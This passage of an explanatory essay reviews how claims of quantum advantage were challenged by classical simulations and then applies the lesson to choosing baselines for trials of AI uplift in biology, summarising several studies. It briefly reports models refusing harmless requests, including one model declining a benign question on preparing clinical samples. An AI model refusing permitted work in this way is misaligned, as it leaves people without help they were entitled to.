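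Zhao and colleagues matched Sycamore's score but not its fidelity. When they compared their amplitudes with exact values from an earlier study, they found a fidelity of about 0.00018, a twelfth of Sycamore's. Seven times that is about 0.0013 rather than 0.002, so even the scores may match less closely than they appear to. LaRose counts the run as the first strong refutation. Someone who thinks the task was to imitate the circuit's distribution as faithfully as Sycamore did could reasonably have disagreed.

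A month later, an overlapping team published a run that did not rely on selecting likely strings. In *Achieving Energetic Superiority Through System-Level Quantum Circuit Simulation*, Fu, Su and colleagues (2024) linked GPUs in groups of 256, so that each job could use 20 terabytes of memory. They also compressed the data that passed between machines, with little loss of accuracy. The full calculation then consisted of only 4,096 jobs. Nine of these make up 0.22% of the total, so completing nine gives about the same fidelity as Sycamore. With 2,304 GPUs, the team ran all nine at once and produced three million samples in 14.2 seconds.

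Energy use had been the quantum machine's last clear advantage. Sycamore used 4.3 kilowatt-hours over its 600-second run, mostly for cooling, while Zhao and colleagues' run used 13.7. The 14-second run by Fu and colleagues used 2.39. When they did select likely strings, they needed only one job on 256 GPUs to reach Sycamore's score, which took 17 seconds and 0.29 kilowatt-hours.

The table lists these attempts on the 53-qubit, 20-cycle circuits. LaRose assigned all the grades except the last, which comes from applying his definition to the later run.

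| Work | Method | Hardware | Time | Fidelity or score | Run in full? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pednault and colleagues, October 2019 | Whole state on disk | Summit | 2.5 days | Exact | No | Challenge |
| Gray and Kourtis, February 2020 | Better contraction order | Summit | 195 days | Fidelity 0.002 | No | Challenge |
| Huang and colleagues, May 2020 | Optimised stem, slicing | Cluster comparable to Summit | Under 20 days | Fidelity 0.002 | No, timed sample jobs | Challenge |
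| Pan and Zhang, March 2021 | Many outputs at once | 60 GPUs | 5 days | Score 0.739 after selection | Yes, but correlated samples | Challenge |
| Pan and colleagues, November 2021 | Cut connections, independent groups | 512 GPUs | 15 hours | Fidelity 0.0037 | Yes | Weak refutation |
| Zhao and colleagues, June 2024 | Shared memory, selection of likely strings | 1,432 GPUs | 86.4 seconds | Score 0.002, fidelity 0.00018 | Yes | Strong refutation |
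| Fu and colleagues, July 2024 | Much larger shared memory | 2,304 GPUs | 14.2 seconds | Fidelity 0.002 | Yes | Strong refutation |

The times in the table do not fall steadily, because the early rows are estimates for one of the world's largest computers and the later ones are real runs on much smaller clusters. The last two rows are for three million samples, which Sycamore produced in 600 seconds. The runs before them aimed for about one million, which took Sycamore 200 seconds.

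### Scoring well without simulating the circuit

Selecting likely strings raises the score without making the simulation more faithful. Pan and Zhang described an extreme case in a footnote. Someone could take the 220 most likely of their two million strings, mix them with 999,780 random ones, and submit a million strings with a score of 0.002, the same as Google's. The correlations would be negligible because nearly all the strings would be random.

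Gao, Kalinowski and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Linear Cross-Entropy as a Measure for Quantum Advantage*, cut the chip into two halves, left out the gates between them, and simulated each half separately on one GPU. Google's researchers had made the same cut in their "patch" circuits but compared the output with what the simplified circuit should produce. Gao and colleagues compared theirs with the ideal output of the full circuit, and it still scored above zero. After selecting the most likely strings, they reached a score of 0.000185 in 0.6 seconds, about 8% of Sycamore's. LaRose's review gives a higher figure for the same method, 0.00027 in about one second, or about 12%.

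The trick works because, when a system has separate parts, their fidelities multiply while their scores, if small, roughly add up. Suppose that each half of a chip has a fidelity of 0.1 and a score of 0.1. The fidelity of the whole chip is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but its score is (1 + 0.1) × (1 + 0.1) − 1 = 0.21, because the formula subtracts 1 only at the end. A program that gets the parts partly right can therefore score well even if its fidelity for the whole chip is very low.

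The score also depends on where the errors occur. A real device makes errors all over the chip, and each one tends to spread and spoil the output. Gao and colleagues' program makes all its errors along one line, where their effects overlap, and leaves the rest of the circuit intact, so the same amount of error lowers the score less.

Gao and colleagues' program reached only 12 per cent of Sycamore's score, and only 2 per cent of the score in a later 60-qubit, 24-cycle experiment. The more serious finding is that if engineers add qubits without changing the number of cycles or reducing the error rate, the device's score falls quickly, while the program's score generally holds up or improves. Gao and colleagues expect the program to overtake such a device eventually. Aaronson had argued in 2019 that Google could defeat any method of faking the score by adding 10, 20 or 30 qubits. He had support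 from a proof he wrote with a student, Sam Gunn, which showed that faking the score is at least as hard as estimating a circuit's output probabilities slightly better than by guessing. But the difficulty of that estimation was only a conjecture, and Gao and colleagues' results contradict at least one reasonable version of it.

These results don't undermine Sycamore's own score. Gao and colleagues calculate that when errors occur independently across a chip, as they seem to have done in Google's experiment, the score overstates the fidelity by only a few per cent. The score is a good measure of a device known to be running the circuit, but a poor test of whether an unknown program has run it. Google needed something close to such a test, because its supremacy claim compared Sycamore with every possible classical program.

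### What remained of the 2019 claim

The 10,000-year estimate was far too high, and better hardware explains little of the error. Pan and colleagues ran their 2021 program as 65,536 jobs of 427 seconds each, on the same model of GPU that Summit used. Summit had 27,648 of these GPUs, each with less memory, so the comparison is rough. At the same speed, they would have finished the jobs in three rounds, or about 21 minutes. Google's estimate for the same supercomputer was about 250 million times longer. In the notation used earlier for uplift, almost all of the error was in B − b, the gap between the best possible baseline and the one Google measured.

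Google's measurements of its own machine held up much better. None of these papers disputes that Sycamore produced a million samples in 200 seconds, or that its gates were as accurate as Google said. The classical methods also made it possible to check the hardest circuits directly, which Google could not do in 2019. Aaronson had called the lack of such a check his "single biggest complaint" as a reviewer, and welcomed IBM's method partly because it might supply one. Fu and colleagues cite a later simulation that verified three million sampled strings in only 2,819 GPU-hours.

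A more modest claim would also have lasted longer. If Google had said only that Sycamore was faster than any classical run so far, it would have been right for nearly four years, until Zhao and colleagues finished their work in August 2023. Google instead published an estimate of how long a supercomputer would need. That estimate was already wrong in October 2019, although nobody showed by how much until two years later.

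The exponential growth in simulation work that Google and Aaronson emphasised remains. Every full simulation in the table uses what Aaronson called a flavour of "brute force", and the work rises steeply as circuits gain qubits and cycles. Pan and Zhang said the same of their own program. After beating Sycamore, Zhao and colleagues concluded that establishing a quantum advantage would require a larger experiment.

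## Which later quantum claims have held

After the 2019 Sycamore experiment, Google and other groups claimed quantum advantage ten more times between December 2020 and March 2024, some with larger random circuits and some with quite different tasks. In December 2024, LaRose graded two of the eleven claims as refuted, four as weakly refuted, two as challenged and three as unrefuted. Judging only by that record, a new claim would have had slightly less than an even chance of escaping even weak refutation.

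Results differ widely between tasks, which the base rate doesn't show. All four weak refutations come from one 2023 paper by Oh and colleagues on Gaussian boson sampling, in which a machine sends specially prepared light through a network of beam splitters and records where the photons come out. In 2020, researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) estimated that a supercomputer would need 10^14 times as long as their machine for this task. Oh and colleagues separated out the part of the light that behaves like ordinary thermal light, which is easy to simulate, and did the hard calculation only for the rest. They generated ten million samples in about an hour. LaRose calls the refutation weak because the USTC machine had run for only 200 seconds.

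Claims based on random circuits have held up better, and only one of the five, Google's from 2019, has failed. In 2021, USTC estimated that the Summit supercomputer would need 8.24 years to simulate USTC's 56-qubit circuits and 48,000 years to simulate its 60-qubit ones. Other groups later reduced the 56-qubit estimate to about four days on 4,480 graphics processors (GPUs) and the 60-qubit estimate to about five years on a Chinese supercomputer, but nobody has run either simulation in full. The last two claims on the list, from IBM and D-Wave, concern simulations of magnetic materials.

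### IBM's 127 qubits and D-Wave's annealer

In June 2023, IBM used its 127-qubit Eagle processor to simulate a grid of interacting magnets. The largest circuits had 60 layers and 2,880 two-qubit gates. IBM measured averages rather than collecting samples, and corrected for errors by increasing the noise and extrapolating back to zero noise. Its researchers argued that neither of the two kinds of tensor network they considered could simulate the experiment.

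Twelve days later, Joseph Tindall and colleagues reproduced the results on a laptop in a few minutes. They used a tensor network with one array per qubit, laid out like the processor, and a method called belief propagation. Updating one array accurately requires the combined effect of all the others, which belief propagation approximates with small summaries that neighbouring arrays exchange until the summaries stop changing. Kshetrimayum and colleagues explain that the method is exact on a network that branches like a tree. Loops cause errors because information can travel round them and be counted again. Eagle's qubits have at most three neighbours each and the loops between them are long, so the approximation worked very well.

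Two days after Tindall's rebuttal, another group simulated only 30 qubits, arguing that the averages depended on about 100 of the 2,880 gates. This took less than a second per circuit and matched IBM's data within one standard deviation, but LaRose compares it to faking the cross-entropy score, since the group did not run the actual circuits. A third group tracked the measured quantity backwards through the full circuit and dropped small terms, which took a minute or two on a laptop. By September, a fourth group had a method that took two seconds, which it also applied to simulated processors of 433 and 1,121 qubits. In *Fast and converged classical simulations of evidence for the utility of quantum computing*, Begušić, Gray and Chan (2024) obtained more accurate results than the experiment had.

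None of these programs simulates the full circuits exactly, which remains infeasible. But IBM's processor also gave approximate answers, so the comparison is fair. Tindall told Schirber, a writer for *Physics Magazine*, that a problem beyond classical methods would eventually appear, though "it could be a very long time from now".

D-Wave makes quantum annealers, machines that gradually change the forces acting on their qubits instead of applying separate gates. In March 2024 the company claimed an advantage in simulating spin glasses, which are magnets with random interactions, on several lattices with more than 560 qubits. It tested two kinds of tensor network and some neural networks on smaller cases, and concluded from how their computing requirements grew that none could simulate the largest cases. LaRose listed the claim as unrefuted but thought the methods used against IBM's claim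 would probably work here too.

Tindall's group at the Flatiron Institute in New York has partly undercut D-Wave's claim of quantum supremacy by adapting belief propagation, a classical method, to two- and three-dimensional spin glasses. Physics World reported that for some of these spin glasses, the classical computation was more accurate than D-Wave's annealer. The institute's parent body announced the result in May 2026 under the headline *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of 'Quantum Supremacy,' Opens New Research Directions*. D-Wave replied that the method does not scale to the hardest problem classes, configurations and measurements in its experiment, according to Quantum Computing Report's *D-Wave Systematically Rebuts Flatiron Claims Reaffirming Beyond Classical Simulation Milestones*. Both sides can be right, because the group matched or beat the machine on some lattices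 but did not attempt the hardest cases. "Overturns" is therefore too strong. But D-Wave had argued from the limits of the classical methods it tried, and that argument is weaker now that a method it left out has done so well.

### New claims and new rebuttals

IBM and the University of Chicago announced a different kind of sampling experiment in July 2026. A classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of a restricted set of gates, called Clifford gates, but the usual methods fail when the circuit also has enough T gates. The team's hardest circuit had 70 qubits in a line, 70 layers of two-qubit gates and 468 T gates. The team used spare qubits to detect many of the errors and discarded the runs where they found any. The remaining 2,051 samples, from 16.1 minutes of running, had a fidelity of at least 0.284, more than 100 times Sycamore's.

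To estimate how much computation a classical simulation would need, IBM searched for a good order in which to combine the tensor network, using software that grew out of Gray and Kourtis's 2020 work. The best order it found without a memory limit involved an array of 2^43 numbers. Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, found a much better order from the circuit's shape. Their program sweeps along the line of qubits instead of forward in time. Neighbouring qubits interact in every second layer, so 35 gates connect the part already processed to the rest. Each of these gates splits into only two terms, which gives 2^35 combinations regardless of the number of T gates. Sycamore's gates split into four terms, which would have given 2^70. They also showed that no other order could make the largest array smaller. Google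 lacked an exact limit of this kind in 2019, though this one applies to only one way of simulating one circuit.

Manabe and colleagues used 256 GPUs to compute the ideal probabilities of all 2,051 strings in 37.3 minutes. They projected that generating samples of IBM's quality would take 10.6 minutes, less time than the quantum computer needed. This is a weak refutation by LaRose's definitions, because the 10.6-minute time is a projection. The strings' score also implied a fidelity of about 0.35, consistent with the minimum IBM claimed for its machine.

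IBM and its partners then revised the experiment, joining the ends of the line to make a 64-qubit ring with 73 layers. A sweep around a ring has two open edges instead of one, which roughly squares the size of the array. Manabe and colleagues judge their exact methods infeasible for the new version.

Classical simulations have partly rebutted other recent claims. The company Q-CTRL claimed a 3,000-fold advantage in simulating electrons on a one-dimensional chain. Feedbagel's *GPU-Accelerated Classical Simulation Narrows Quantum Advantage Claim for Fermi-Hubbard Model* (2026) summarises a June paper that describes a classical simulation run on four GPUs. The simulation used a tensor network with 15 times the bond dimension of Q-CTRL's own classical comparison; bond dimension limits how much entanglement the network can hold. It covered the full period simulated in the quantum experiment and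 continued beyond it. In April 2026, another classical method reproduced part of an experiment on a trapped-ion computer, but only where the simulated particles did not interact.

At least one new claim separates tasks that people confused in earlier disputes. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026), which appeared in September and uses 61 qubits, separately estimates the computation needed to calculate exact probabilities, to sample at the experiment's fidelity, and to match only its score. It describes its main estimate as specific to one algorithm. Classical attacks also continue with *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026), which appeared in November and targets another family of sampling experiments.

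AI does not appear to have found the classical method behind any of these rebuttals. That may change, since *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (2026) treats classical simulation as a main area of a field in which AI systems could do research. AI has already settled a related theoretical question by proving the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (November 2026) that the proof rules out very large quantum speed-ups for computing a yes-or-no property of huge numbers of random bits. Most researchers had not expected such speed-ups to exist, and he says the result "doesn't kill quantum supremacy".

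### What has stood

Google ran two larger random-circuit experiments in 2023, one with 67 qubits and 32 cycles and the other with 70 qubits and 24 cycles. This time its researchers accounted for the classical methods that had been used to challenge their 2019 claim. They estimated that Frontier, a newer supercomputer than Summit, would take 10,000 years to draw a million samples from the 67-qubit circuits, even if it used all its memory and lost no time moving data. If it also used disk storage, as IBM had suggested, they estimated 12 years. No one has published a full classical run of either experiment, or of the random circuits Google ran in 2024 on Willow, its 105-qubit chip.

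Quantinuum's trapped-ion computers have fewer qubits than Willow but make fewer errors, and any two of their qubits can interact directly. Aaronson's July 2026 post *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail* reports that their cross-entropy scores are of order 1, whereas Sycamore's was 0.002. Classical simulations competing with Sycamore had reduced the computation they needed by a factor of about 500 by producing mostly noise. Against a nearly noiseless machine, that reduction largely disappears.

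In October 2025, Google announced its quantum echoes experiment, which outputs a number that another quantum computer could reproduce. The processor runs a random circuit, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures another qubit. Without the disturbance, the two runs would cancel and the second qubit would return to its starting state. The disturbance makes the average reading vary from circuit to circuit in a way that is hard to predict. Google repeated this sequence before measuring, which makes the result even harder to compute. It estimated that a supercomputer would take 13,000 times as long as the quantum processor to reach similar accuracy on 65 qubits.

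Google had not tested belief propagation, which had done well against IBM's and D-Wave's claims. Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues tested it in *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026). With moderate computing resources, the method already failed on two 23-qubit circuits from the experiment. It worked on up to 28 qubits when they substituted weakly entangling gates, so it probably failed because of the circuits rather than a poor implementation. But all five researchers had Google affiliations, and a failed attempt by people who wanted the method to succeed would be better evidence.

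| Claim | Date | LaRose's grade, December 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 53-qubit random circuits | 2019 | Refuted | Refuted |
| USTC and Xanadu, four photonic experiments | 2020–2023 | Weakly refuted | Weakly refuted |
| USTC, 56- and 60-qubit random circuits | 2021 | Challenged | Challenged |
| Google, 67- and 70-qubit random circuits | 2023 | Unrefuted | Unrefuted |
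| IBM, 127-qubit magnet simulation | 2023 | Refuted | Refuted |
| D-Wave, spin glasses | 2024 | Unrefuted | Matched or beaten on some lattices |
| Google, Willow random circuits | 2024 | Not listed | No full classical run |
| Google, quantum echoes | 2025 | Not listed | Unrefuted |
| Trapped-ion particle simulation | 2025 | Not listed | Matched only without interactions |
| Q-CTRL, one-dimensional electrons | By June 2026 | Not listed | Results reproduced, advantage narrowed |
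| IBM and Chicago, 70-qubit line | July 2026 | Not listed | Weakly refuted |
| IBM and Chicago, 64-qubit ring | 2026 | Not listed | Unrefuted |
| IBM computers, 61-qubit random circuits | September 2026 | Not listed | Unrefuted |

### Hagar and Aaronson on the same record

Amit Hagar, a philosopher of science at Indiana University, reviews the "noisy intermediate-scale quantum" era in *The NISQ Trap* (2026). The term refers to the years since 2018, in which quantum computers have had many qubits but no full error correction. He argues that every flagship claim from this period except quantum echoes ran into one of three problems within eighteen months: someone reproduced the result classically, the task turned out to have a structure that classical methods can exploit, or a theorem showed that such circuits are easy to simulate.

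His explanation is that noisy machines can run only short or highly structured circuits, which are also the ones classical algorithms handle best. This fits IBM's 2023 experiment well, because the sparse connections between Eagle's qubits made belief propagation accurate, but it fits the larger random circuits poorly, because Google and Quantinuum have run deep circuits with little structure and still measured a signal.

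For Willow's random circuits, Hagar relies on an October 2025 theorem about noisy circuits in which distant parts of the output become nearly independent once the parts between them are known. A classical program can then build up samples patch by patch. Aaronson objected that the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with circuit depth. Hagar answered that a later theorem in the same paper removes this dependence, because noise erases the effect of the early layers. Aaronson held that this happens only when the output is close to pure noise, which the experiments' scores rule out. Hagar disputed this account of the mechanism, and said it was an open question whether the algorithm would be practical for the actual experiments.

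That concession matters because Aaronson's claim is about practice. He agrees that noisy machines eventually become easy to simulate, and says the field has known since the 1990s that a lasting advantage needs error correction. But he holds that for about two years the sampling experiments have "quite clearly" beaten what any existing classical computer can easily simulate, barring a breakthrough in classical algorithms. Hagar describes the theorem as conditional and asymptotic (it describes how running time grows, not how long a particular job takes), and acknowledges that nobody has replicated Willow's samples. The theorem would not count even as a weak refutation on LaRose's scale. Aaronson has the better case about what today's classical computers can do.

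Aaronson and Hagar agree that the main weakness of the sampling experiments is that nobody can directly compute the scores of the largest circuits, just as Google could not in 2019. In Aaronson's words, checking the samples directly "seems just as intractable for a classical computer as spoofing the samples". Looking at the samples alone does not help either, because the probability is spread over so many strings. Researchers have designed cryptographic protocols that let a classical computer check a quantum one, but Hagar notes that no advantage experiment has used them. Experimenters must therefore still extrapolate the scores from easier circuits and models of the machine's errors. Hagar thinks this makes Aaronson's argument circular, because the score that is supposed to show that a circuit is beyond simulation comes from the same extrapolation. Aaronson replied that well-tested theories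 can justify strong conclusions before anyone does the direct experiment.

The problem probably explains some of the wider doubt. When the physicist Dominik Hangleiter polled audiences at research meetings, fewer than half thought anyone had demonstrated quantum advantage, according to The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Advantage Has Likely Been Achieved*. IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* calls the older scores a "proxy of a proxy". IBM instead calculated a minimum fidelity for its 2026 experiment, using the error checks and a matching Clifford circuit that a classical computer could simulate.

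Quantum Echoes avoids part of the verification problem because a second quantum computer could confirm its result. But Hagar points out that Google checked its values against exact answers only up to 40 qubits and multiplied the raw readings by a correction factor of about 20. He also found a classical method in Google's supplement that drops some gates and takes minutes to hours per circuit, compared with 2.1 hours on the quantum processor. Google excluded this method because nobody can determine the error from the missing gates at 65 qubits. Nobody can directly determine the processor's error at that size either, so the claimed 13,000-fold speedup depends partly on whose extrapolation one accepts.

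### What the lasting claims have in common

A large margin when announced has been a poor guide to whether a claim will hold. USTC claimed a speedup of 10^14 for its first photonic experiment and Google claimed more than a billion for its 2019 experiment, while the quantum echoes claim of 13,000 has survived so far. Margins have lasted better when claimants calculated them after others had improved the classical methods. Google's 2023 estimates, for example, already allowed for most of the techniques that had reduced its 2019 estimate of 10,000 years.

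Outsiders matter because they try methods the claimants did not think of. IBM in 2023 and D-Wave in 2024 each tested several classical methods, but neither had ruled out belief propagation. IBM now supports a public Quantum Advantage Tracker, where people can submit quantum results and classical challenges to them. Outsiders have scrutinized quantum echoes less than random circuits, so its survival is weaker evidence.

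Public data and checkable outputs make a false claim easier to refute, so they do not by themselves help a claim last. LaRose says Google's release of its circuits and samples greatly sped up the work challenging its Sycamore claim, and Manabe and colleagues needed IBM's published strings to test its 70-qubit claim. IBM's 2023 claim was refuted within two weeks, partly because anyone could compare a classical answer with the published averages. A claim that survives public checking deserves more confidence than one that nobody can check.

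There are too few claims to say how much each of these features contributes. One paper accounts for four of LaRose's eleven grades, and most of the claims that still hold are recent. Google's 67- and 70-qubit experiments have held for just over three and a half years. Google's 2019 claim had held for slightly longer than that when Zhao and colleagues finished the run that beat it.

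## Choosing the baseline for an AI uplift claim

Google's 2019 claim failed because it depended on a limit to what classical computers could do, and other people then found better ways to use them. Claims about AI uplift also depend on a limit. A rule-in claim assumes a limit on what people can do without the AI, while a rule-out claim assumes a limit on what they can do with it. The parallel in the table is an inference from the two records, not a finding by researchers in either field.

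| Claim | What it says has a limit | How someone could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019: Sycamore did what no classical computer practically could | Classical computers | Do the task faster on a classical computer |
| Rule-in claim: the model takes people beyond what they could do without it | Publicly available tools | Get the same results with public tools |
| Rule-out claim: the model cannot take people to the threshold | The model itself | Get better results from the model |

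The classical computer in the 2019 dispute corresponds to public tools in a rule-in claim, but to the model itself in a rule-out claim, because people can find better ways to use the model after its developer has finished testing.

Claims that a model gives uplift therefore need a different baseline from claims that it doesn't. A stronger baseline makes uplift harder to show, so a developer who wants a claim of uplift to last should use the strongest one available. A weak baseline is safer for a claim of no uplift, because if people using the model do no better than people using a search engine, they are unlikely to outperform people with better tools. Some thresholds specify the baseline, as OpenAI's biological threshold does by naming the tools of 2021.

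### Four possible baselines

Evaluators have four main options, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| People with no tools | How much does the model add to what people already know? |
| People with internet search | How much does AI add to what anyone can look up? |
| People with internet search and older or open-weight models | How much does this model add to the AI that people already have? |
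| Trained experts without AI | Can the model stand in for specialist training? |

Comparing a model's users with people who have no tools reveals little about danger, since a good textbook would also provide uplift. In most trials, the comparison group could search the internet. Giving that group other AI models as well makes the baseline stronger, especially if they are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers cannot withdraw open-weight models after release, so these remain available whatever safeguards a company puts on its next model.

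Open-weight models can also be very good. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a September blog post, compared several models' answers to a harmless question about preparing clinical samples. A molecular biologist gave 85% to the best answers from two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 75% to the answer from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. One question marked by one person is weak evidence, but it suggests that a control group with only a search engine now lacks a useful tool.

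Comparing people who use a model with experts who don't varies both the people and their tools, so it does not measure uplift in the strict sense. The comparison suits thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-2, which concerns whether a model can substitute for scarce specialists.

### The first trials

In an early randomised trial published in 2024, the RAND Corporation assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with an AI model as well. RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64), according to Gupta and colleagues. If the AI model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. With so few teams, only a very large effect would have been detectable, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

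OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students the same year and found at most mild uplift from GPT-4, which was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In 2025 Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, with only eight to ten people in each group. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) Anthropic found no evidence of uplift in another trial, in which eight people did practical laboratory work.

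### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial so far is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from the research group Active Site. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Participants received goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

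The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Models may still have helped with parts of the work. In a task that involved keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days earlier. Of the 22 steps tracked across all the tasks, 21 were reached by a larger share of the model group than of the internet group.

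Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to AI made people about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI access could therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, made no difference or more than doubled it. They added this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the measure they chose in advance.

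### What 153 people can show

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. They calculated that about 75 people per group would give them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. In a separate survey, experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. The study's assumption and the survey's predictions both overestimated what novices could do without AI.

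A standard formula shows what the trial could detect at the lower rate. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = 6.18 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where p₁ is the success rate without models and p₂ is the rate with them. The 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.842)², which sets the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.066 and p₂ = 0.20,

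n = 6.18 × (0.062 + 0.160) / 0.134² ≈ 76.

The models would therefore have had to triple the completion rate, to about 20%, for the trial to detect the effect reliably. The trial used a stricter statistical test suited to small numbers, which raises the required rate to about 22%. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13 for a significant result.

Detecting smaller effects requires far more people. Detecting a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would take about 250 people in each group, and detecting a 1.42-fold increase would take about 1,200. Hong and colleagues similarly calculated that their study had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

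Whether this matters depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the study with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold uplift would raise the completion rate to 33%, an increase that a trial with only 25 people per group could usually detect. Active Site's result is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a fivefold uplift under these conditions, but poor evidence that the models did not double their chances.

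Larger trials would narrow the range, but this one cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. One of the trial's researchers wrote in a METR essay that most of the cost is fixed, so testing another model on participants already recruited is fairly simple. The researcher also counts the baseline as a result, because experts had disagreed widely about how much novices could do unaided. Future researchers can now plan for a rate near 6.6% instead of 18.8%.

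### Written and computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Their 57 novices worked through eight sets of biology problems. Ten of them, mostly from non-scientific backgrounds, answered the written questions and alternated between working with AI models and without them. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did longer tasks, mostly involving programming, either only with AI models or only without them.

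Zhang and colleagues report that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They describe the interval as one for an odds ratio, which slightly exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of accuracies. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The effect is still large, although the results for the written questions depend on only ten people.

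Access to models raised scores on seven of the eight sets of problems. On a virology troubleshooting test, for example, people scored 28% with models and 5% without. On the eighth set, a long virology task, people scored 53% with models and 58% without, but the researchers had given every participant the key research paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this turned a search for information into a reading exercise. The result is less reliable because part of the instructions was missing and the models refused some requests, but it's a useful warning about baselines, since one well-chosen document may have been enough to remove the models' advantage.

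The study also compared novices who had models with experts who could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. The novices did better on three of the four tests with expert scores, including the virology test, where they scored 28% and the experts 22%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question on these tests, while the novices had up to 90.

More time might not have helped the experts much, since novices without models hardly improved as the hours passed. But experts know better where to look and might have made more of an extra hour. Until someone tests experts with the same 90 minutes, the finding that novices with AI outperform them holds only for experts given 30 minutes.

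If the finding holds up in a fairer test, it will also change how the baselines rank by strength. On written biology problems, a novice with AI models from 2025 would be a stronger baseline than an expert with a search engine.

### Why the two results differ

The models explain little of the difference between the two trials, because participants in both could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But the tasks were very different. Someone answering a written question can submit what the model suggests, while someone in a laboratory has to carry it out. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, also infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. In Active Site's trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching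 someone.

Poor manual skills were only part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined one task from the trial in which participants first had to choose materials from a supplied list, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as choosing correctly, and 12 of them completed the task. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt.

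On the corrected count, the success rate at the practical stage was as high as 41%, rather than 21%. The rate may be lower for novices in general, since the 29 who made the right choices may also have been the most able. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice and that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift even if novices' manual skills were no better.

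*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that a lack of laboratory experience is a weak protection against misuse. Active Site's trial gives this some support, since more than half of the internet group completed the cell task, which many people had expected to require hands-on teaching. But very few completed every task, even after eight weeks.

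Time limits also affect the size of the gap. Active Site's internet group had up to 156 hours to learn from its mistakes. The model group finished the cell task sooner, so a trial that stopped after four weeks might have found a larger difference there. In Zhang and colleagues' study, most of the written tests allowed 90 minutes a question. A longer limit might not have narrowed that gap, because scores stayed almost flat for people without models and generally rose for people with them.

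Finally, the trials counted success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored each problem separately, whereas Active Site's main measure required success at three tasks, so a participant who completed two of them with the models' help counted the same as someone who completed none. Some of the difference between "4.16 times" and "no significant uplift" therefore comes from what the researchers measured. Participants in both trials may also not have used the models to their full capability.

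### Amazon's three groups

Gupta and colleagues' study at Amazon was larger than either trial, with 527 non-experts, and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each type, one group spent a six-hour day writing a plan with only a search engine, and a second group did so with a model from the start. A third group used a search engine on the first day, then spent four hours on a second day revising the plan with the model. The researchers could therefore measure how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch separately from how much it helped them improve an existing one.

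Their test for "material uplift" required a score to rise by at least 10% of its scale, and the rise had to be statistically significant after correcting for the many scores tested. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this test. In at least one field, the model significantly improved one kind of plan and significantly worsened the other.

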